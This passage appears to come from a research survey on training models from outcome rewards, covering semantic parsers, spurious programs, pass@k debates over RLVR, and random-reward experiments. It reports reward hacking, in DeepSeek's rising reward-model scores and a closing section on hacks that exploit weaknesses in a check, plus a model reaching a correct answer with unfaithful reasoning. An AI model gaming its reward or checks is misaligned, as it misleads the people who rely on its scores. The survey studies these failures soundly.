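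DeepSeek used the reward model for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because in longer runs its scores kept rising while the language model got worse at programming contests, a case of reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains saving preference rewards for last differently, saying the model's reasoning had to be solid first. Both explanations could be true, but only DeepSeek's accounts for stopping after 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that long reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing remains an open problem.

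### How far outcomes can reach

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect learning from outcomes to spread well beyond math and code. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, for example by rating a cake recipe after only reading it. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences, such as whether someone who ate the cake enjoyed it. Their main argument is that an agent trained on an expert's ratings can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

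AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language, is a good example of learning from outcomes that can be checked. It began with about 100,000 human proofs, generated another 100 million by trial and error with a proof checker, and became the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker is an ideal source of feedback, but most goals have nothing comparable.

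For those goals, Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that selects measurements to suit the user. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone who wants to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would correct the choice of measurements over time, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of automatic learning. This is close to Roth's idea of using signals that already exist, but Silver and Sutton only sketch the proposal and offer no experiment.

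Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and so provide little evidence about research as a whole. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

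The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Silver and Sutton predict what new kinds of reward will make possible, while Kapoor and colleagues describe what current systems can do. The practical disagreement is over whether feedback on open-ended work can be fast and clear enough to train on. R1-Zero's training checked several answers per second, but a Spanish exam might give one result after months of lessons, and that result would also depend on how hard the student had worked.

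Automatic checks can be too slow to use much in training. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects when training R1 because the tests took too long to run. R1 outperformed 96% of human competitors on the programming contest site Codeforces, compared with 59% for V3, its general-purpose predecessor. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the score rose only from 42.0% for V3 to 49.2% for R1.

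Research outcomes are even harder to check. Reviewers who reject a paper are prejudging it in Silver and Sutton's sense, because they judge it before seeing its consequences. A reward grounded in those consequences would have to wait until other scientists had tried to build on the work. For now, a developer who wants to train a model to do open-ended research must either wait for that evidence or rely on a judge that the model may learn to fool.

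## Where the first correct output comes from

A learner can't start from failures alone. AGGRESSIVE and the marginal likelihood method, for instance, learn nothing from a question until some program for it gives the correct answer. Random guessing is unlikely to find one, since the 2010 learners ran at most seven programs per question and the Texas question alone allows 28,561 combinations of symbols. The first successes therefore have to come from something besides the feedback, and in every system so far that has been knowledge people supplied before training began.

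### A word list and a few hand-set weights

For the 2010 parser, Clarke and colleagues listed English words for each function and constant, averaging 1.42 words per function and 1.07 per constant. The function `next_to` had "borders", "next" and "adjacent", while the constant `illinois` had only "Illinois". They also chose starting weights by hand for three features and a constant term, using feedback on the training questions, so in effect people did the first round of trial and error. With these weights, the parser answered 22.2% of the training questions correctly before any automatic learning.

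Type rules probably account for some of those early successes. Once the parser has matched "capital" and "Texas" to the right symbols, the rules allow only one way to combine them, `capital(const(texas))`. The parser can therefore get a short question right even if it has no information about grammar.

Writing the word list requires someone who knows the formal language, and gold programs are expensive because they require the same expertise. But the list is much less work, because it grows with the number of symbols in the language rather than the number of training questions.

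### Saving the best program so far

A neural network with random weights starts from a worse position, because nothing in it links "borders" to `next_to`. In *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016), Chen Liang, Berant and colleagues trained such a network to write queries for Freebase, a database with 82 million entities and values and about 23,000 kinds of relation between them. (Chen Liang is not the Liang of the marginal likelihood method.) One of the query functions, `Hop`, follows a relation from one entity to another, for instance from Abraham Lincoln through "place of birth" to Hodgenville.

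A program with two hops could combine the relations in about 529 million ways. The interpreter reduces this number by running each part of a program as soon as the network writes it. After `Hop` from Lincoln, for example, it offers only the relations that Freebase records for Lincoln. This leaves fewer than 100 choices per step on average, or under 10,000 combinations for two hops.

The training then finds its own substitutes for gold programs:

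1. For each question, search for up to 100 promising programs and run them.
2. Save the program with the highest reward so far, choosing the shortest if several are equally good.
3. Train the network to reproduce the saved programs, as if they were gold programs.
4. Repeat the search with the improved network. The process usually settles after five to eight rounds.
5. Start again with a new random network and train it with REINFORCE, but always give the saved program at least 10% of the probability.

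Only the saved programs carry over to step 5. Continuing with the network from step 4 gave worse results, because training got stuck.

The reward is the F1 score of the returned list of answers, so a partly correct list earns something. On 620 validation questions, the methods compared as follows:

| Training method | F1, training questions | F1, validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 55.1 | 47.8 |
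| Saved programs alone | 68.6 | 60.1 |
| REINFORCE with saved programs | 83.0 | 67.2 |

At the start, REINFORCE alone barely learns from working programs because their probabilities are close to zero. The saved program's guaranteed share fixes this. Widening the search in stages also helped. The first rounds allowed only `Hop` and at most two expressions, and later rounds added a filter and a third expression but used only relations that had appeared in earlier successes. The best programs found this way had an average F1 of 89.5, compared with 78.5 when the search allowed everything from the start.

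On the test questions of WebQuestionsSP, a set of real questions about Freebase, the system scored 69.0. An earlier parser, STAGG, scored 66.8 when trained on answers and 71.7 when trained on gold programs, so the new system's score falls a little under halfway between the two. The two parsers also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

Liang and colleagues stress that their system needs no hand-designed features, but it did start with other kinds of knowledge. Separate software identified the entities in each question, and the network began with word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. These were trained on 840 billion tokens of ordinary text, and removing them lowered validation F1 by 5.5 points. Pretraining was already helping with the first successes, although on a small scale.

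### Fifty thousand random programs per question

MAPO, the 2018 method that keeps successful programs in a memory, finds the first ones by brute force before training. A random policy generated 50,000 different programs for each question in WikiTableQuestions, a set of 18,496 questions about Wikipedia tables. For WikiSQL, which is larger and has simpler questions, it generated 1,000 per question.

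An experiment in which Liang and colleagues removed one part at a time shows how much depends on this search:

| Training method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | under 10% | under 10% |
| MAPO without the systematic search | under 10% | under 10% |
| MAPO without a minimum weight for the memory | under 10% | under 10% |
| MAPO | 42.3% | 72.2% |

These are accuracies on development questions, with results for the full method averaged over five runs. The third row is more surprising because the learner fails even with successes in memory. It weights them by their current probability, which is almost zero in an untrained network, so it barely trains on them.

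For WikiTableQuestions, the developers narrowed the random search with rules that allowed 19 of the functions only when the question contained a suitable word or part of speech. For example, the program for "which nation is before peru?" finds Peru's row and then uses `previous` to move up one row. The search could try `previous` only because the question contains "before". The rules applied only during this first search. The paper describes MAPO as needing no manual feature engineering, but these rules serve much the same purpose as the word list of 2010.

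The published test scores of 74.9% on WikiSQL and 46.3% on WikiTableQuestions come from combining ten models. A single model scored 72.6% and 43.8%, respectively. The best earlier result on WikiTableQuestions was 43.7%, so nearly all of the reported improvement on that dataset came from combining models. On WikiSQL, the best parser trained on gold programs scored 78.5%.

### Counting what a model can already do

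Pretraining made most of these techniques unnecessary for language models. R1-Zero's starting model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so ordinary sampling produced correct answers to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning would be nearly impossible without such a starting model, because there are far more possible texts than moves in Go or an Atari game.

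Researchers also argue that a model's initial ability limits what it can learn this way. If the model learns only from successes that it already produces, training may only make those successes more common, an effect called sharpening, rather than teach it to solve problems that were previously beyond it.

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

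pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems are within reach at all. To get a steadier estimate, researchers write n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 0.54 short of certainty, which leaves 0.46.

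If training only sharpens, pass@1 should rise and pass@256 should stay the same or fall. If training adds abilities, both should rise.

### More reliable, but not broader

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on checked answers in math, programming and questions about images. Most were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

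They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through its training on competition problems:

| Training steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The rise in pass@1 is large, though part of it may come from better formatting, since the base model often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses. The fall in pass@256 is clear on the competition problems, where the final model solved about 43 fewer of the 821, but much less clear on MATH500, where the difference is four problems. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same benchmark, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues' claim that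 base models consistently outperform trained models given many attempts is therefore too strong even for their own data.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. The programming results show the same pattern, and guessing is even less likely to explain them because a guess rarely passes every unit test.

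Their best evidence for sharpening is a list of the problems each model could solve. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek's R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This training gives the model complete solutions to imitate, so it can learn steps it would rarely have tried.

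### Evidence for new abilities

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers another explanation for the falling pass@256, arguing that training for too long on questions the model can already answer makes its answers less varied. The steady decline in the table above fits this explanation.

The same work gives two experiments in support. In the first, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This is limited evidence, because the same result can occur by chance. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts without any training. The second experiment avoids this weakness. When training used only the questions with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256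 across the whole benchmark rose above the base model's. A developer may therefore be able to avoid the narrowing by choosing harder questions.

Yue and colleagues suggested that agents might get past the limit because they act over many steps and receive information along the way. *KARL* (2026) tested this with an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen, which the paper presents as evidence of more than sharpening. But sixteen attempts are too few to tell. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from 5% to 40%, the trained agent would succeed within two attempts 64% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model within sixteen, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

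Sometimes the same result supports either conclusion. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked the small model OLMo-2-1B as it trained on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, "proving the knowledge was already there". The initial 94.5% shows that the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts, but by the usual test a rise in pass@256 is evidence against pure sharpening.

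Part of the dispute is about what should count as a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give a simple example. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If training on single steps raises each to 70%, the chance becomes

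0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The untrained model would fail 128 attempts in a row about 73% of the time, so a researcher would probably record the problem as unsolvable. The trained model would solve it within eight attempts 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new ability, even though training only made existing steps more reliable. With 1,000 attempts, however, the untrained model would have a 91% chance of solving it too, so whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the researcher allows.

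The experiments used invented systems of algebra, so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers. Three families of models were trained only on single operations and were then tested on problems with two to five operations. Success on these problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the single steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse while the average improved, which may explain why pass@256 can fall even as a model learns to solve longer problems.

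Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write a solution but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1, so the base model could write most of the solution itself but made a few bad choices. Favoring outputs to which the base model already gave high probability brought no improvement, which suggests that the useful choices did not come just from strengthening its existing preferences.

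Evidence from models' internal activity is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but had one by the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities. Bangera and Gupta tested how well a model's internal activity reveals mistakes in reasoning, and found no meaningful change at any of 13 points in training. The two studies used different measures, so both findings could be correct.

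### Improvement from random rewards

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, an accurate check might matter less than it seems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with worse and worse substitutes for the check. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Improvement on MATH-500 |
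|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what the model had already learned. Shao and colleagues found one likely source in the model's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right about twice as often as the others. Training on random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

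Random rewards can have this effect because the clipping in GRPO limits increases in probability more for rare tokens than for common ones. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches its limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its limit of 1.08. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, so the clipping tends to make the model's common behaviors more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the reliable improvement disappeared, and individual runs got better or worse by chance.

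The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, improved little or got worse with random rewards, but correct rewards often still helped them. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

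*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal layers and also traces the improvement to memorized answers.

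Neither code nor contamination seems to be the full explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards with clipping mostly change how varied a model's answers are. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

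These experiments show that a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the feedback taught the model anything, especially when the only model tested is a Qwen model. They don't rule out that accurate feedback is useful.

### How much was paid for in advance

For the parsers, the saving in annotation was mostly real, although people still had to supply the answers. Writing gold programs for the 18,496 questions in WikiTableQuestions would take about 1,540 hours at Roth's estimate of five minutes each, while MAPO's trigger words fit on a single page.

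The saving is harder to measure for language models. Nobody wrote the pretraining text as labels for a particular task, and one pretrained model can serve thousands of tasks. But the text includes many worked solutions to math problems, and a model that learns to predict them gets something close to full supervision. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the pretrained models could already solve, given enough attempts, nearly every problem that the models trained with feedback solved. Feedback made them much more reliable, which matters because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

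This limit is not necessarily fixed. Yue and colleagues followed their model for 450 steps, Shao and colleagues trained for about 300 and Wang and colleagues for 100, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400. With longer training, small improvements in individual reasoning steps can add up to solutions that the base model would almost never have found.

A first success also does not guarantee learning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some examples even when they are rewarded for answering them correctly. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), earlier theoretical work found that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers.

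Knowledge supplied before learning from feedback begins matters most for a task that pretraining barely covers, such as writing queries in a company's private formal language. A pretrained model might fail every attempt, and someone would again have to write a word list, some type rules or a few gold programs before the model could learn anything from the feedback.

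## Right answers from wrong programs

A program can return the right answer without meaning what the question means. Lee and colleagues name such spurious programs as one of the two main difficulties of learning from responses, along with the size of the search. Spurious programs do more harm than ordinary failures because they receive +1 feedback, which moves the learner toward the mistake. Some return the right answer by coincidence, while others pass because of a weakness in the check, and a model that trains on that check for long enough can learn to rely on that weakness.

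### The man in the yellow hat

Guu and colleagues studied the coincidences on SCONE, a dataset of instructions for changing small worlds. In one of its three domains, Scene, the world is the row of people in colored shirts and hats. One instruction reads:

*The man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue.*

The correct program is

`move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))`

The same man also has a red shirt, and the place to the left of the woman happens to be position 1. A shorter program therefore produces exactly the same scene:

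`move(hasShirt(red), 1)`

A parser that trains on the second program learns to connect "the man in the yellow hat" with a red shirt, which will be wrong in most other scenes.

The average SCONE example had at least 1,600 consistent programs, nearly all of them spurious. In Scene, for instance, a program can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, and these options multiply across the example's five instructions. With 4.4 working programs per instruction, the whole example would have 4.4⁵, or about 1,650.

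An untrained parser is also more likely to write many spurious programs because they are short. The parser writes a program one symbol at a time, with each function after its arguments. In this notation, the spurious program has four symbols (`red hasShirt 1 move`) and the correct one has six (`yellow hasHat blue hasShirt leftOf move`). If an untrained parser chose evenly among ten symbols at every step, it would write the spurious program with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the correct one with a probability of 10⁻⁶, making the spurious program 100 times as likely.

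Training then widens the gap. The parser searches mainly among programs that already have a high probability, so it finds the spurious one, receives a reward of +1, and raises that program's probability further. If the search never reaches the correct program, that program's probability stays low, so the next search misses it too.

### Sharing the credit more evenly

Finding both programs isn't enough, because the usual updates divide the credit in proportion to each program's current probability. This is true of expected reward and of marginal likelihood, which maximize the same quantity for a single question. Guu and colleagues added an exponent, β, that makes the shares more equal:

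share(z) = p(z | x)^β / Σ p(z′ | x)^β

The sum runs over the working programs that the search has found. Suppose it has found two, a spurious program with a probability of 0.1 and the correct one with a probability of 0.001:

| Weighting | Share of the spurious program | Share of the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (marginal likelihood) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

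In a simplified parser with a separate weight for every program, one marginal-likelihood step of size 1 would raise the spurious program's weight by 0.89 and the correct program's by 0.009. With equal shares, the increases would be 0.40 and 0.50, so the gap between the two weights would start to narrow.

Giving equal shares of credit to all working programs relies on many examples to work, because when nearly all of those programs are spurious, the spurious ones still receive nearly all the credit. Whenever an instruction mentions a yellow hat, the correct program contains `hasHat(yellow)`, while the spurious programs might use a red shirt in one scene and position 3 in another. Guu and colleagues point out that the spurious contributions may therefore cancel out, while the correct ones add up.

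They also used a randomized beam search, which fills the beam one place at a time. With probability ε it takes a random continuation, and otherwise it takes the most probable one left. With a beam of 32 and ε = 0.15, it fills about five places at random at each step, so a correct program with a low probability has some chance of surviving.

The full method combines the randomized search with a suitable β. These are the percentages of test examples in which the final world was right after all five instructions:

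| Method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 44.6 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Marginal likelihood with beam search | 47.3 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| Guu and colleagues' method | 52.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 |

The improvement is large in Scene, but in Tangrams the method only equals REINFORCE. Separate tests with a simpler version of the parser help explain the difference. In Scene, an ordinary beam of 32 gave 20.1% accuracy. Enlarging it to 128 lowered accuracy to 13.9%, whereas randomizing the beam of 32 raised it to 33.5%, and switching to equal shares raised it further to 42.4%. In Tangrams, equal shares lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%. Tangrams programs can refer to an object only by its position, so there are probably fewer spurious programs to guard against, and ignoring the parser's own probabilities does more harm than good.

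Another change limited the damage from spurious programs instead of avoiding them. The simpler parser used the last four symbols it had written as context for the next one. Guu and colleagues replaced these with the objects the program had picked out so far. If a program picks the right man for the wrong reason, the parser can still learn the remaining steps from it. With ordinary marginal-likelihood weights, this change raised accuracy in Scene from 33.5% to 43.1%, about as much as equal shares did.

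The training objective can score the worse parser higher. One training instruction identified two men by their shirts and hats. For this instruction, the parser trained with ordinary beam search put 88.7% of its probability on an incorrect program that moved the second person to position 2. Guu and colleagues' parser gave its most probable programs that produced the right result less than 30% in total, but some of them were correct. The first parser did better on this example by marginal likelihood, but on the test examples it identified people only by position, never by shirt or hat.

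### Rebuilding the question from the program

A question's words contain information that the answer lacks, and a learner can use them as a second check on the program. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, trained a second network to reconstruct each question from the program. A program that left out or distorted the meaning should make the question hard to recover. For a question about which baseball teams Dave Eiland coached, their basic parser ranked a query for the teams in Eiland's batting statistics above the query about coaching. Adding the reconstruction check reversed that order.

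Reconstruction raised F1 only slightly overall, from 17.30 to 17.33 on one set of Freebase questions and from 32.4 to 33.1 on another. Adding a list that linked phrases to database relations raised the scores to 18.22 and 37.6. The small gains from reconstruction make sense because the second network has no correct programs to learn from either. It learns from the parser's guesses, so if the parser keeps turning "coached" into batting statistics, the network can learn to turn batting statistics back into "coached". The list gives both networks some information that doesn't depend on those guesses.

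### Changing the facts

A program that is right by coincidence will usually give a wrong answer if the facts change. Liang and colleagues used this when they replaced the Jobs database. In the original database, close to half of the questions had an empty answer because no job met the conditions, so any program with impossible conditions passed on those questions. *Taming SQL Complexity*, a 2025 paper on judging whether two queries are equivalent, describes the same weakness in current tests, where many different wrong queries return nothing on sparse databases and so appear correct.

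The replacement database had 100 invented jobs. For each job and each possible property, such as "the company is IBM" or "the language is Java", the computer added the property with a probability of 0.8. A program that asks for IBM jobs and one that asks for Java jobs return the same answer only if the two properties agree for every job. For one job, the chance of agreement is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

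The probability for all 100 jobs is 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Subtler mistakes rarely go undetected either. If the question is about IBM jobs that use Java, a program that returns all IBM jobs goes undetected only if every IBM job uses Java, which has a probability of 0.84¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Some of the invented jobs have several employers at once, but this doesn't matter for telling programs apart. The harder problem is finding the right answers, which nobody can look up for an invented world. Liang and colleagues got them by running the gold programs, so this remedy used the annotations that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

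### Asking people about invented tables

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, asked people for the answers instead. They worked with questions about Wikipedia tables, such as "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" for a table of an athlete's results that included these columns:

| Position | Venue | Year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Hungary | 2001 | 47.12 |
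| 1st | Finland | 2003 | 46.69 |
| 11th | Germany | 2005 | 46.62 |
| 1st | Thailand | 2007 | 182.05 |
| 7th | China | 2008 | 180.32 |

The correct answer is Thailand, and three different programs return it. The correct program finds the last row with "1st" in it and returns the venue. One spurious program returns the venue of the first-place finish with the longest time. Another subtracts 1 from the year in the bottom row and returns the venue for the resulting year, 2007.

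Pasupat and Liang's search was much more thorough than beam search. It grouped partial programs that returned the same result, which let it find every working program up to a size limit. It found the correct program for 76% of 300 questions, compared with 53.7% for beam search. But it also found about 25,000 working programs per question, so the parser needed some way to narrow them down. Their filter works like this:

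1. Make 30 invented tables by drawing new values for each column from the original column. Keep sorted columns in order, and make sure that anything the question mentions still appears.
2. Run every working program on all 30 tables, and group the programs that always agree with one another. This gives 1,237 groups per question on average.
3. Choose the five tables whose answers should separate the groups best.
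4. Ask people to answer the question for those five tables, and discard every group that disagrees with them.

In one invented table, the first-place finishes are in Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32, and in China in 2005, with a time of 47.12. The correct program now returns China, while the program that looks for the longest time returns Germany.

When Pasupat and Liang simulated perfect answers by running gold programs, the answers for the five tables eliminated 98.3% of the spurious programs. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable, eliminating every program for 11.3% of the questions and the correct programs for another 9%. For the remaining questions, they eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs. The paper's abstract reports only the 92.1% and omits the fifth of questions for which the filter failed. Allowing a program to disagree with one of the five answers reduced the share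 of questions left with no program to 3%, but it eliminated only 78% of the spurious programs.

Still, removing 92.1% of the wrong programs could help a learner a great deal. The correct group contained about 3,000 equivalent programs on average. If a question had that many correct programs among 25,000 working ones, about 12% would be correct before filtering and about 63% afterward. Pasupat and Liang didn't train a parser on the filtered programs, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. The filter also needs five more answers per question, or about 71,000 for the 14,152 questions in their training set, and more if several people answer each question.

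### Test suites for SQL

If a gold query already exists, running it on any invented database gives the right answer without asking anyone. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) used this to make a stricter check for SQL in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. A query passes only if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in a test suite.

It is hard to choose databases that reveal mistakes. Suppose the gold query selects people aged 34 or over and a model's query selects people over 34. The two return different results only if the database includes someone who is exactly 34. Zhong and colleagues therefore made about 94 slightly altered copies of each gold query by changing a number, swapping a comparison or deleting a piece. They generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables, many containing values close to those in the queries, and kept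 a database only if it distinguished the gold query from an altered copy that the earlier databases had not. This left 42 databases per query on average. The original databases alone failed to distinguish 5% of the altered queries from the gold queries, compared with less than 1% for the random ones.

They then used the suites to test 21 models on the 1,034 development questions of the Spider benchmark. On average, 6.5% of a model's queries passed on the original database but failed the suite. The share rose from 3.6% for easy questions to 11.0% for the hardest, and to 17.6% for one model. Testing on a single database is therefore least reliable for complicated queries, where developers most need a check.

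Running the gold queries on the full suites took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. A faster check may be enough for training. Testing each query on just one random database gave the same verdicts as the full suite for all 21 models. Zhong and colleagues suggest this for training, where an occasional error matters less, but still recommend the full suite for evaluation.

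Some databases now allow SQL queries to call a language model, for instance to judge whether a review is positive, and these queries are harder to check by running them. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested the usual comparison of results on two such systems. The comparison rejected 90.9% of the flawed queries on one system but only 33.3% on the other. One flawed query passed despite lacking a command to remove duplicates, because the database happened to contain none. The comparison also accepted only 36% and 25% of the correct queries, so it rejected correct queries at a higher rate than it accepted flawed ones. The published percentages are consistent with samples of just 11 and 3 flawed queries, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

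### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A language model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested only n = 2, found that it failed, and concluded that no solution existed for any larger n either. The final answer was correct, so an automatic comparison with the answer key would have passed it, even though the model had not proved the claim for larger n.

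This seems to be common in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The share was 44% to 63% on grade-school math problems and 59% to 84% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The study scored each piece of reasoning and counted anything below 0.8 as flawed, so these figures depend on that cutoff. Some of the flaws may have had no effect on the answer.

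Training doesn't necessarily fix flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* examined only responses with correct answers and found better reasoning on questions that were easy for the model from the start. On the examples that models failed to learn, the reasoning behind correct answers stayed poor throughout training. The language model GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning, so the scores include its errors. Still, this poor reasoning is one possible explanation for why rewarding a correct answer sometimes teaches a model nothing it can use on other questions.

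There is a good argument that rewarding answers still favors correct reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) starts from an ideal case in which correct reasoning always leads to the right answer and flawed reasoning never does. In that case, the group-relative update makes correct reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The paper acknowledges that real models also reach right answers by coincidence.

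The argument can survive quite a lot of coincidence. Suppose that a model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts at a question, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time. The overall success rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Flawed reasoning then accounts for 0.24/0.42, or 57%, of the right answers. With a standard deviation of 0.494, the average advantage is still (0.9 − 0.42)/0.494 = +0.97 for correct reasoning and (0.3 − 0.42)/0.494 = −0.24 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favors correct reasoning on average, even though most of the responses it rewards use flawed reasoning.

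Training favors flawed reasoning if it succeeds more often than correct reasoning. This can happen on hard problems, where a careful solution has many steps that can go wrong and a lucky generalization has only one. Even if flawed reasoning succeeds less often on average, a particular shortcut that always reaches the right answer gets as much credit as a correct solution, just as `move(hasShirt(red), 1)` earns the same +1 as the correct program. A developer could also reward the reasoning steps, but that requires someone or something to judge them.

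### From accidents to reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. Spurious programs exploit the same gap, and the update treats the two alike because both earn the reward. But a spurious program usually depends on the facts of one example, such as the color of one man's shirt, while a hack depends on a weakness in the check that is often the same for every example.

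The difference between accidents and hacks matters a lot over a long training run. Accidents tend to vary from question to question, so adding questions helps to average them out. A hack is rewarded on many questions, so more training makes it more common. Some behavior falls in between. Guu and colleagues' baseline parser always identified people by position. This was not cheating, but it worked throughout training, so there was little to discourage it.

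Zhong and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2020. They noted that someone could always construct a wrong query that passed their test suite because it differed from the gold query only in extreme cases. They had never seen a model produce one, but they recommended checking again later, since researchers would start to optimize for the test, as reinforcement learning does automatically.

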